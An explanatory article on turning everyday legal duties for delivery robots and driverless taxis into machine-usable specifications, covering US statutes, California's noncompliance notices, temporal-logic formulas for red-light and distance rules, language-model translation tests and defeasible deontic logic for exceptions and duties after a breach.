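# Specifying everyday legal duties for robots: written rules and learned behaviour

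## What the law asks of a robot in everyday places

Robots that work among people, such as sidewalk delivery robots and driverless taxis, are subject to ordinary legal rules. They have to stop at red lights, and they may not carry goods out of a shop before someone has paid. Legislatures and courts made most of these rules for people, who can read a sign, know what a till is for and can ask when in doubt. Specifying a legal duty for a robot means putting the rule into a form a machine can act on. Engineers have done most of this work for cars, so most of the examples and nearly all of the measurements concern traffic law.

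Suppose a customer has bought a kettle through a shop's website, and a delivery robot has to fetch it. On the way, the robot crosses a street at a pedestrian signal. At the shop, it picks up the kettle and leaves.

A *duty*, or obligation, is something the law requires someone to do or not to do, such as waiting at the kerb while the signal is red. A *prohibition* is a duty not to act, such as the duty not to take the kettle without paying for it. A *permission* leaves an act lawful, either because a rule allows it or because no rule forbids it. For example, once the signal changes, the robot may cross but does not have to.

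To check any of this, a program needs statements that are true or false of particular things. Logicians call these *predicates* and write them like functions. For example, red(signal) is true when that signal shows red, and paid(item) is true when someone has paid for that item. Deciding whether a predicate is true at a given moment, from a camera image or a sales record, is called *grounding*, and it can go wrong even when the rule is correct.

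A *planner* searches for or produces a sequence of movements towards a goal, here the shop door and then the customer's address. A *policy* is a function, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot observes into actions. Engineers often train a policy on *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of the behaviour they want, such as a person steering the robot over a few hundred crossings. The robot's *specification* defines what counts as compliance, and may consist of formulas, examples, written instructions or a numerical reward.

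### Who answers for the robot

Legal duties apply to persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies. A delivery robot is neither, and it has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose. "The robot's duty" is therefore shorthand for a design requirement, and an operator or maker is responsible if the robot fails to meet it.

One approach is to hold the operator liable for what the machine does. FindLaw's *Virginia Code Title 46.2. Motor Vehicles § 46.2-908.1:1. Personal delivery devices* provides that any person or entity who uses a personal delivery device (the usual statutory term for a sidewalk delivery robot) to engage in criminal activity is criminally liable for that activity. This would presumably cover an operator who sent robots to collect kettles that nobody had paid for. It applies much less clearly to a robot that left with an unpaid kettle because of a software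 fault, since nobody used the robot to commit a crime. The shop would then more likely make a civil claim, and Virginia requires operators to carry at least $100,000 of general liability insurance.

Other provisions are worded as if the machine itself had the duty. The Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) gives the text of section 316.2071 of the Florida Statutes, under which a delivery device must "obey all official traffic and pedestrian control signals and devices". The section also permits the device to operate on sidewalks and crosswalks, and prohibits it from doing several things, including carrying hazardous materials. It gives the device all the rights and duties of a pedestrian in the same circumstances, except that the device must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them or with traffic.

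The rest of the Florida section places the burden on the person who owns and operates the device. It may use a sidewalk only while its operator is actively controlling or monitoring it, and its owner-operator must insure it for at least $100,000. It must also carry a plate with an identifying number and the operator's name and contact details, so a bystander who sees the robot go through a red signal can find out whom to call. The section does not cover payment for goods. For the kettle, the operator has to look to the general law of sale and theft, which has no special rules for such machines.

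Other jurisdictions follow the same pattern, with small differences that matter to an engineer. The D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives a permit holder permission to operate the robot, but requires the robot itself to obey traffic control devices and signs. A robot in the District must also yield the right-of-way to traffic. The New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* has a signal clause almost identical to Florida's and, like Florida's law, requires the robot to yield to pedestrians. It adds that state and local police may enforce the traffic laws.

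Laws that treat sidewalk robots as pedestrians do not make them legal persons. Virginia passed the first such law in 2017. FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* notes that these statutes typically give robots the mobility of human pedestrians, which has led some commentators to talk of personhood. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona law gives delivery robots same rights as pedestrians*, Kelly Townsend, the state representative who sponsored Arizona's version, warned against thinking of the robot as "a human with rights" and said the wording was meant to make the machines obey the laws. The pedestrian comparison is a drafting device that saves the legislature from writing separate rules for sidewalk robots, but leaves the maker to work out what a pedestrian's duties mean for a machine on wheels.

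### California's notice of noncompliance

Driverless cars made the problem more acute, because traffic enforcement depends on there being a driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits for autonomous vehicles. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that an officer had to issue a citation to a licensed person, and that the violation then went on that person's driving licence. When police in San Bruno stopped a robotaxi over an illegal U-turn, they found nobody in the driver's seat.

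In California, police notices go to the manufacturer under section 38752 of the Vehicle Code, which Assembly Bill 1777 added in 2024. The section took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 38752*, but it could not operate until the DMV issued regulations. Those regulations were approved on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and police have been able to issue notices since 1 July 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the detailed procedure for vehicles in commercial service.

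A peace officer who observes an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance by an autonomous car fills in a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The form must state the alleged violation, its date, time and location, and the car's licence plate. It must also confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged, which distinguishes a breach by the software from one by a human driver.

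If the officer has stopped the car, the officer leaves the notice with the registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative who has come to the scene. Otherwise, the officer has 72 hours to send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked the form for priority review. An officer may mark it this way after seeing driving that reasonably suggested a danger of injury to others.

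In the review that follows, the DMV may ask for technical information on the state of the sensors, audio and video of the stop, the driving system's acceleration, braking and steering commands, and camera footage showing which objects the system was tracking. It can also send the company a Preliminary Information Notice, a demand for facts about an incident, and a police notice is one of the listed grounds for sending one. The DMV can shorten the time for a reply if it believes an imminent hazard may exist, and the regulations give running a red light as an example. The company may have to report every incident of the same type, the software version and what it has done to prevent a repeat. Records like these can help to show whether a car failed to detect the red light or detected it and drove on, since the two faults need different repairs.

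The deployment regulations attach no fine to the notice, although news outlets have called it a ticket. Under section 38752, whose text is in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can still dispute what happened. The pressure on a company comes from its permit, which Groveman said the DMV may restrict or suspend if the company cannot correct a problem or if violations recur. Restrictions can limit the number of cars, their hours of operation, and the areas, types of road and weather in which they may run, or can require a human on board again.

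The DMV must ordinarily give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which must be held within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. To have the order lifted, the manufacturer must satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the deficiencies.

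The DMV used a sanction of this kind in November 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo was barred from the state's freeways on 11 November, after its cars had entered closed construction zones and one had tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo kept its service on surface streets (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), so the order removed only freeways from the permit. The DMV called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard", a finding that does not require a police notice. The episode is therefore good evidence that the permit sanction has force, but it is little evidence about the notices themselves. No count of the notices issued since July seems to be public.

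Opinions on the notices differ. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San José State University, argued that official pressure is the only way to make companies do better. State senator Dave Cortese thought the new rules might not change much about how companies operate in the short term. The governor signed Cortese's own bill, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The law allows local financial penalties when robotaxis obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000.

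### Preventing a breach and punishing one

The notice procedure starts only after the car has run the light. A robot maker needs to design for compliance beforehand, and the California DMV's permit rules require it. When applying to deploy its cars, a manufacturer must certify that the driving system is designed to detect and respond to roadway situations in compliance with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except where a departure is necessary to enhance the safety of the occupants or other road users. The manufacturer signs under penalty of perjury, and it must also certify that it will update the system by the date any relevant change in the law takes effect.

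Later sanctions alone cannot make robots follow the law, partly because they don't change a machine's behaviour directly. A human driver who remembers last year's fine may brake earlier at the next amber light, but a self-driving car's trained policy has no memory of penalties imposed on the company. The threat of a restricted permit affects the car's behaviour only if engineers find the fault, change the specification or the training, and release new software. Until then, every car with the same software is liable to repeat the mistake.

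Waymo's experience on freeways shows how uncertain that route can be. The company withdrew from freeways in May 2026 because of trouble at construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In November the DMV found that the corrections had not stopped the incursions, even though a regulator had been watching closely and the company had strong reason to fix the fault.

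Sanctions also cannot repair every harm. A shop can usually recover a kettle or its price, but no penalty can undo the injuries of a pedestrian hit by a car that ran a red light. Enforcement also depends on someone, such as an officer, seeing the violation, and a robot that leaves a shop with the wrong box may attract no attention. The maker therefore has to build the duty into the machine in advance, in a form that lets the robot work out whether it may proceed while it is still at the kerb or the shop door.

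### Written predicates and training examples

California's certification specifies the required result and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The two basic methods are writing the duty as predicates and training a policy on examples of people or machines complying with it.

A written rule for the crossing might read, "If red(signal) is true and the robot is at the kerb, it must not enter the crosswalk." A lawyer can compare this with the statute. When the legislature changes the rule, an engineer can change the line, which helps with a duty to update by a fixed date. But someone has to think of the cases in advance, and this rule doesn't cover a signal that has failed or a police officer who waves the robot across. Florida's ban on unreasonable interference with pedestrians is even harder to write as a rule, because no short list of predicates captures "unreasonably".

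Examples suit that kind of standard better. A policy trained on many recordings of considerate behaviour on crowded sidewalks may learn how much room to leave, even if nobody can state the distance as a rule. But a lawyer then has no written statement of the duty to inspect. The recordings may include people who crossed on red, and the policy may have learned a behaviour that only coincides with the duty in the data, such as stopping when other pedestrians stop. It would then do well in every test with a crowd at the kerb but fail on an empty street.

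The two duties on the errand differ in whether a recording shows the relevant facts. A recording of someone waiting at a red signal includes the signal, which explains the waiting. Payment often leaves no visible trace, so a customer who paid on her phone and a thief can look identical on camera as they walk out with a kettle, and a policy trained only on the pictures can't distinguish them. In the shop, the robot needs access to a record of the sale, and paid(item) is a natural way to represent what that record shows. For the signal, either a written rule or a trained policy is at least possible, and many designs combine them by using a written rule to block some of the movements a trained policy generates.

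## Writing a traffic signal duty as logical predicates

An engineer who wants to write the red-light duty as a formula has to start from an exact legal text. Under *Provisions applying to signs in Parts 2 and 3* in the United Kingdom's traffic-sign regulations, a red signal means that "vehicular traffic must not proceed beyond the stop line".

This rule covers road vehicles such as driverless taxis. It is a better one to translate than the pedestrian rule because it states a duty. Under the same regulations, a red figure means that pedestrians should not use the crossing, in the interests of safety. A delivery robot built to that wording would be following advice, whereas Florida's statute requires such robots to obey pedestrian signals.

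### Turning the sentence into a formula

"The stop line" can be ambiguous because some British junctions have two. *Using the road* reprints Rule 178 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users. The rule requires motorists to stop at the first white line when the light is amber or red, which leaves room for cyclists to wait ahead of them. A driver who has already passed the first line when the signal turns red must stop at the second. In the Australian state of Victoria, a driver may have to stop at a stop line, at a sign or at the nearest lights. AustLII's *Victorian Consolidated Regulations* gives the example of a driver who is allowed to set off on one green light but then meets a red one on the road they are entering.

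A program therefore needs a predicate such as governs(signal, line), which is true when the signal controls the line for the car's lane. The program can usually get the answer from a map. Lanelet2, a map framework for automated driving, has an interface for retrieving traffic lights, signs and speed limits, as Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll note in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020).

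"Proceed beyond" needs a definition too. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information site, discusses a driver who brakes at amber and stops just as the light turns red, with the front of the car over the line. Lawyers can argue about whether that car has passed the line, but a predicate must be either true or false for every position. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) treats a car as crossing when the line is in front of it at one time step and no longer in front of it at the next. The predicate cross is therefore true only for an instant, so a car that entered on green and is still clearing the junction when the light turns red is not crossing, as most drivers would expect.

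Finally, red(signal) must also be true for the two seconds before green when British signals show red and amber together, because the regulations attach the same prohibition to both displays. The duty then becomes:

G(cross → ¬red)

The sign ¬ means "not". The arrow means "if … then", and an if-then statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. G stands for "globally" and means that the statement in brackets is true at every moment. The whole formula therefore means that at every moment, if the car is crossing the line, the signal is not red. If we name the objects and write ∧ for "and", the formula becomes G((governs(s, l) ∧ cross(c, l)) → ¬red(s)), for every signal s, line l and car c.

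Suppose a program checks a recorded drive ten times a second. While the car approaches and waits, cross is false, so the statement in brackets is true whatever the signal shows. When the car crosses, the statement's truth depends on the signal's colour. If cross and red are both true at even one time step, the formula is false for the entire drive.

The direction of the arrow matters. "If crossing, then not red" is equivalent to "if red, then not crossing", but "if not red, then crossing" would require the car to be crossing the line whenever the light was green. Experts can get this wrong too. Manas and colleagues' English sentence for crossing gives a condition under which a car counts as having passed the line, but the arrow in their formula points the other way. A proper definition needs both directions. With only the published formula, a program could set cross to false at every step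 and never record a violation.

### The amber light

The formula tests a completed drive, and a parked car satisfies it. A car travelling at full speed five metres from the line when the light turns red also satisfies it at that moment, although the car can no longer brake in time to avoid a breach. To drive lawfully, the car has to act before there is a breach for the formula to detect.

Amber exists for this purpose. Under the British regulations, it prohibits the same thing as red, except for a vehicle too close to stop safely before the line. The amber light must last three seconds, give or take a quarter of a second.

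The exception must specify when to measure whether a car is "too close" to stop. If a program measured this at the moment of crossing, every moving car would qualify, since no car can stop in zero metres. A driver could ignore the amber until stopping became impossible and then claim the exception. The Hong Kong regulation that CLIC quotes avoids this by applying the test when the signal first appears.

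Suppose a car approaches at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², which is firm but comfortable. It travels 13.9 m before braking and another 13.9² ÷ (2 × 3) = 32.2 m while braking, so it can stop before the line only if it is at least about 46 m away when amber appears. If it keeps its speed, it covers 41.7 m in the three seconds of amber, so it can reach the line before red only if it is within about 42 m.

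A car 44 m from the line will stop about two metres past it if it brakes. If it keeps its speed, it will cross about a fifth of a second after the light turns red, when the amber exception, read literally, no longer applies. Accelerating might get it across in time but would break a 50 km/h speed limit.

The size of the gap depends on speed. These figures use the same reaction time and braking:

| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered in 3 s | Gap |
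|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 26.7 m | 30.0 m | none |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 36.0 m | 36.0 m | none |
| 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 46.1 m | 41.7 m | 4.4 m |
| 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) | 63.2 m | 50.1 m | 13.1 m |

For speed v, reaction time r, braking rate b and amber time T, the gap disappears when vr + v²/(2b) is no greater than vT. Dividing by v and rearranging gives v ≤ 2b(T − r), which is 12 m/s here. An amber time of 2.75 seconds, the shortest within the British tolerance, would lower the limit to 10.5 m/s.

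The duty at the line therefore also limits the car's speed as it approaches, even while the light is still green. The car can speed up again once it is close enough to reach the line within the amber period. The engineer derives this limit from the prohibition, the signal timing and the car's braking ability, because the regulations do not state it.

It also depends on what counts as stopping "safely". From 44 m, the car could stop by braking at 3.2 m/s² instead of 3, and braking at about 3.5 m/s² would close the gap at 50 km/h. A court might well find either rate safe on a dry, empty road but not with a lorry close behind.

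An Austrian tribunal chose its own constants in JUSLINE's *RS UVS Kärnten 1996/05/07 KUVS-412/4/96* (1996). It held that a driver can no longer stop safely if, when yellow begins, the car is closer than its braking distance plus about half its reaction distance. The tribunal halved the reaction distance because Austrian signals warn drivers by flashing green before turning yellow. With the figures above, the threshold would be about 39 m instead of 46 m, and a car with three seconds of yellow could always either stop safely or reach the stop line before red.

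### What each temporal logic adds

G belongs to *temporal logic*, a family of formal languages for saying that something holds always, eventually, until something else happens, or within a time limit. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the simplest of these in common use for traffic rules, and it expresses the order of events. Besides G, it has F for "at some later moment", X for "at the next step" and U for "until".

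Victoria's red-light rule already has this form. A driver must not pass the line until the lights show green or flashing yellow, or show nothing at all. With ∨ for "or", this becomes:

G((red ∧ at_line) → (¬cross U (green ∨ flashing_yellow ∨ dark)))

The standard U also requires the awaited event to happen eventually. A car waiting at a signal stuck on red would therefore fail this formula by the end of the recording, even though it had done nothing wrong. The "weak until" operator accepts endless waiting, so it is the better choice here.

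LTL cannot express how long anything takes in seconds. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators. For example, the British rule on the length of amber becomes G(amber_starts → F[2.75, 3.25] red), which means that red follows between 2.75 and 3.25 seconds after amber starts. That duty falls on whoever runs the signal. For the driver, Manas and colleagues give a rule on indicating before overtaking:

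G(overtake(ego, other) → P[0,t] turn_signal(ego))

"Ego" is the usual name for the car under test. The English version requires the car to signal for t seconds before overtaking. But the paper defines P as true if the condition held for at least one moment in the past t seconds, so a single blink would satisfy the formula. Requiring the signal throughout would need a different operator, meaning "at every moment in the past t seconds".

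Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities such as speed and distance, and can give the margin by which a rule is met or broken as well as whether it is met. Suppose a car must stay at least 25 m behind the vehicle in front, written G(gap ≥ 25), where G means "always". If the gap shrinks from 31 m to 24 m and then grows to 28 m, the rule has failed by one metre, because the margin under G is the lowest value reached. A planner can use this number to choose the movement that leaves the most room. In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) see this margin as useful for duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance. They also describe work that trained a neural network on such margins to predict when another driver was about to break a rule.

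The extra precision is less useful for the red light, because the signal is either red or not. An engineer who wants a margin has to base it on another quantity, such as the distance to the stop line while the signal is red.

None of the three logics has built-in terms for places. Rule 171 of the Highway Code requires a driver at a stop sign to stop and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. In *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, Schwammberger and Alves (2021) could express the waiting in LTL with "until", but could represent the gap only as a label that was true or false. They therefore extended a spatial logic, which describes the road ahead as a row of adjoining pieces, such as the car, then free road, then free space on the junction.

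*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) defines a safe gap as free space at least as long as a quantity called size. The paper leaves the value of size open because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. The logic therefore makes the form of the rule precise, but someone still has to supply a value for size.

### Who decides what distance is safe

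German law requires a driver to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops. The standard way to turn this into a number is to suppose that the front car brakes hard and the rear car brakes after its reaction time. The required distance is then

d = v_r t + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b_r and b_f are their braking rates, and t is the rear driver's reaction time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the third gives the distance the front car travels. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The formula compares only where the cars stop, so a full check needs an extra case. A faster rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front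 car's.

Suppose both cars travel at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and the rear one takes a second to react. If they brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and the safe distance is 13.9 m. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 3 m/s², the safe distance is 34 m. A German rule of thumb, which takes half the speed in km/h as the distance in metres, gives 25 m. A car keeping 20 m would therefore comply with the first version and break the other two.

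Courts have filled in some of the gaps the legislature left. The German statute requires only a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking, and Esterle and colleagues cite a ruling that a truck must be at least 10 km/h faster than the vehicle it overtakes. They found no figure for cars, so they used the same one. German law also permits passing on the right in dense traffic, which they defined as eight or more other vehicles within 20 m.

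Constants can also come from recorded driving. Manas and colleagues' survey describes a system by Yu and colleagues that sets its thresholds from large collections of human driving, including hundreds of lane changes used to work out how far sideways a car must move before it interferes with others. One advantage is that this resembles how courts judge reasonable conduct. But it can also turn a common bad habit into the standard, and no legislature or court has approved the resulting thresholds. The survey mentions another project that allows a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match enforcement in practice. Such a robot would be designed to exceed the limit slightly, and a regulator may view that differently from a human driver's lapse.

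### Formalised codes and recorded traffic

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first wrote traffic rules using abstract terms such as "safe distance", then defined each term by position, speed and acceleration. The rules covered overtaking and the distances it requires. The team used Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify the definitions and generate the code that monitors a car. The proof protects against programming mistakes, but it does not establish that a court would accept the definitions.

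Esterle and colleagues extended the coverage to a set of German rules for dual carriageways. They first split each legal rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes the required behaviour. They then look for exceptions and add to the premise the condition that none of them applies. Finally, they break both parts into predicates. Every rule then has the form G(premise → conclusion), like the red-light formula.

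For example, German law prohibits a driver who is being overtaken from speeding up. In the formal version, a car must not accelerate when it is near and to the right of another car. The team defined "near" as within 3 m and ignored acceleration below 0.5 m/s².

They wrote six such rules and converted each formula into a small state machine that follows a drive step by step. They then replayed recordings of real traffic from a merging section in Germany and another in China. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording and more than 2% in the Chinese one broke the zipper-merge rule, under which cars from two lanes take turns where one lane ends. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind. Drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China.

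These figures depend heavily on the constants. Esterle and colleagues found many more distance violations than an earlier study by Rizaldi's group, which they attribute to including a one-second reaction time. So a tailgating rate of 8% could mean that drivers often break the law or that the formula is stricter than the law, and we can't tell which from the recordings. The Chinese figures are even harder to interpret as lawbreaking, because they come from applying German rules to drivers in China.

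The recordings also helped the team find mistakes. A predicate that almost every driver violates is probably wrong, and the team corrected several this way. The method works best for gross errors. If engineers keep adjusting a predicate until most drivers pass, it ends up describing what people do, which may not be what the law requires.

Translating a law into logic can also reveal problems in the law. Esterle and colleagues found that the German zipper-merge rule contradicts the right of way of traffic on the main carriageway, because the statute makes neither an exception to the other. Human drivers mostly manage despite the conflict, but once the two rules are written as formulas, no behaviour can satisfy both where they demand opposite things.

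Also in 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised motorway rules from German traffic law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. According to the 2025 survey, they worked with legal experts so that their definitions would follow precedent, which Esterle's team had left to future work. This can supply detail missing from the statute. For example, they used the half-speedometer rule of thumb where the statute gives no figure.

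Traffic lights came later, in Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's 2022 paper *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They wrote rules for junctions with signals, with signs only and with neither, and tested them on recorded traffic. They designed the predicates for reuse with other countries' laws. The red-light formula is a good candidate for reuse because crossing a line and showing red mean much the same thing almost everywhere. Terms such as "safe distance" are harder to reuse, since their constants may come from one country's court rulings.

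A monitor can also run while the car is driving. According to the survey, a system that Yu and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2024 continuously checks distances and speed limits. It can override the planned path or trigger emergency braking when a value passes its threshold, and its records can help investigators after a crash. For a red light, such a monitor must check the car's predicted path, because a warning at the stop line comes too late for the car to stop.

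Most projects in the survey handle a subset of traffic law, such as motorway driving or basic signals, and nobody seems to have formalised any country's full traffic code. The published measurements mostly show how often human drivers in recordings break the formulas. They are not evidence that a car using the formulas would drive lawfully, and they do not cover duties outside traffic.

### Readable rules and machine translation

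Temporal formulas are hard for lawyers to check. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) used Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run as a program. They worked on the Highway Code's junction rules (170 to 183) and tried to keep the wording close to the original. One rule allows a vehicle to enter a junction if it has a green light and does not have to give way to another vehicle.

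Their rule for detecting red-light violations is easy to read but leaves a choice unstated. It flags a vehicle that has a red light and is not stopped. Because the rule does not mention the stop line, whether it flags a car still braking towards the line depends on which area the monitor covers. Under G(cross → ¬red), that car commits no violation. The team tested the system only in a simple simulation with three roads and two junctions, and assumed that all sensor readings were correct.

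Writing rules by hand is also slow. In the TR2MTL project, Manas and colleagues tested whether large language models could translate traffic rules into MTL. They collected 50 rules, mostly from German law and the Vienna Convention, and wrote a correct formula for each. They gave each model two worked examples and a list of permitted operators, ran every rule through it five times and kept the most common answer.

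GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, and 43.75% when they did not. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 66.66% and 39.58%. The best open model, StarCoder, reached 50% with reasoning. An older tool without a large time vocabulary, nl2ltl, reached 29.16% on a simplified version of the task. These percentages are consistent with a test of 48 rules, presumably the 50 minus the two examples, so each rule counts for about two percentage points.

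GPT-4's most common mistakes were wrong logical connectives, including the if-then arrow. Wrong predicates were the next most common. For instance, one German rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", but a literal translation with ∧ would apply only to a car that was at both at once. None of GPT-4's formulas broke the grammar of MTL, so an automatic grammar check would have accepted every wrong translation. A person who understands both the law and the logic still has to read the output, and the researchers present the system as an assistant for such a person.

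The researchers also did some of the hardest work themselves, by replacing vague phrases with concrete ones before giving the text to the models. For example, German law requires drivers to go no faster than they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle, and the researchers changed this to a speed below the maximum limit. The new wording is easy to translate but changes the rule's meaning, because a driver in thick fog can lose control well below the limit. The accuracy figures exclude this rewording and measure only the translation of the clarified rule into a formula.

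The GPT models in the test date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. No comparable test of newer models on legal traffic rules seems to have been published. The survey describes a more cautious alternative, in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted English and an ordinary program converts them into MTL. The same sentence then always produces the same formula, and the experts remain responsible for the wording.

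## Exceptions, conflicting duties and what is owed after a breach

A driverless taxi is waiting at a red light when a police officer steps into the junction, holds back the side traffic and waves the taxi through. The taxi should go, but going breaches the formula G(cross → ¬red), because cross and red are both true as the taxi passes the line.

The obvious repair is to write the exception into the condition:

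G((red ∧ ¬officer_waves) → ¬cross)

This works for one exception, but real traffic codes have many, and they overlap. Henry Prakken's 2017 study of Dutch traffic rules gives an example. Drivers must keep to the right as far as possible, except in a motorway traffic jam. In either case, they must follow the instructions of authorised officials. If each rule is written as a separate formula, the keep-right rule needs one exception for jams and another for officials' instructions. The traffic-jam rule also needs an exception for officials' instructions, as do the rules on signals, signs and stopping at junctions.

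A single article in the Dutch regulations gives officials' instructions priority over signs and rules. An engineer who works with plain formulas has to write this exception into every formula. If the legislature later gives the power to another kind of official, the engineer must update every copy, and any formula they miss will still look correct and pass most tests.

### Letting one rule beat another

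*Defeasible deontic logic* keeps the rules short and states separately which one wins. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with duties and permissions. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger applicable rule defeats it. A specification in this logic has three parts: facts, which are the predicates true at the moment; if-then rules; and a priority relation, which lists the winner for pairs of rules that can clash. For the officer at the red light, it might read:

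r1: red ⇒ O(¬cross)

r2: red, officer_waves ⇒ P(cross)

r2 > r1

O means "it is obligatory that" and P means "it is permitted that". To test a conclusion, the program first looks for an applicable rule that supports it, meaning one whose conditions are all among the facts. It then collects every applicable rule with a conflicting conclusion. It accepts the conclusion only if each conflicting rule is overridden by an applicable rule that supports the conclusion.

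When the only fact is that the light is red, r1 applies and r2 does not, so the taxi has a duty not to cross. When the officer waves, both rules apply and their conclusions conflict, but r2 has priority over r1, so the taxi may cross. r1 itself is unchanged and determines the taxi's duty again as soon as the officer walks away. Classical logic cannot do this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion that already follows.

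If the engineer forgets to write r2 > r1, neither rule overrides the other, and the program derives neither the duty nor the permission. This is better than an arbitrary choice because the gap shows up in testing. The taxi still needs a default for such cases, and staying behind the line is the natural one.

r2 also contains a legal mistake. Dutch law requires road users to follow an official's instructions, so for a Dutch road the conclusion should be O(cross). With P(cross), a taxi that stayed at the line while the officer waved it across would comply with its specification.

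Now suppose a power cut has switched off the signal, as one did across much of San Francisco. The only fact is dark, so r1 does not apply and the program finds no duty at all. If the design treats everything that no rule forbids as permitted, the taxi can drive straight into the junction. Suppose the local law requires drivers to treat a dark signal like a stop sign. The engineer then adds:

r3: dark ⇒ O(¬cross)

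r4: dark, stopped, junction_clear ⇒ P(cross)

r4 > r3

This covers the ordinary case, but an officer may well direct traffic at a junction where the lights are out. Because r2 requires both a red light and a wave, the taxi would ignore the officer until the junction was clear. The engineer has to remove the red-light condition from r2 and give r2 priority over r3 as well. Priorities keep such repairs small, but someone still has to notice that they are needed.

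Missing facts are a bigger danger. If the camera fails to detect the officer, the taxi waits at the red light and annoys people, but if it fails to detect the red light, r1 never applies and the taxi has no duty to stop. A safer rule would forbid crossing any line that a signal controls and let a detected green light defeat that prohibition, so a taxi with a dirty lens would stay where it is.

The reasoning itself takes little computation. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that the time needed to compute every conclusion in basic defeasible logic grows in proportion to the size of the rule set. Researchers have run a logic of this kind on a robot that pushes cubes.

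### Duties that begin with a breach

Suppose the taxi misjudges an amber light, brakes late and stops in the middle of the junction on red. It has broken one duty and now has another, to get out of the way. This second duty is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that arises because someone has broken an earlier one.

Once a vehicle has crossed on red, the temporal formula for the red-light rule is false for the entire drive, so it cannot be used to choose what the vehicle does next. A planner that checks only this formula would rate clearing the junction and blocking it for an hour as equally bad.

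Ordinary deontic logic has a different problem, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. The delivery robot's errand gives a version of it:

1. The robot must not leave with an unpaid kettle: O(¬leave).
2. It ought to be that if the robot does not leave with one, it does not go back to the shop: O(¬leave → ¬return).
3. If it does leave with one, it must go back: leave → O(return).
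4. It has left with one: leave.

These four statements are compatible in English. In standard deontic logic, however, the first two give O(¬return), because whatever follows from duties is itself a duty, and the last two give O(return). The logic does not allow opposite duties, so the statements contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so they would imply every possible duty.

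Rewriting the third statement as O(leave → return) removes the contradiction, but the statement then adds nothing to the first one. A robot that never leaves with an unpaid kettle automatically satisfies "if it leaves, it returns". It also satisfies "if it leaves, it throws the kettle in a canal", so the logic doesn't distinguish the right response to the breach from an absurd one.

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo dealt with this in 2006 by adding a *compensation operator*, written ⊗. The expression b1 ⊗ b2 means "do b1; failing that, b2". For the two errands it gives:

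unpaid(kettle) ⇒ O(¬leave ⊗ return)

red ⇒ O(¬cross ⊗ clear_junction)

At first, only the duty written before the operator applies. The second duty begins when the facts show a breach of the first, so a robot still standing in the shop has no duty to return. A chain can also include a third duty, which could require the robot to alert the person operating it if it cannot get back because the shop has closed.

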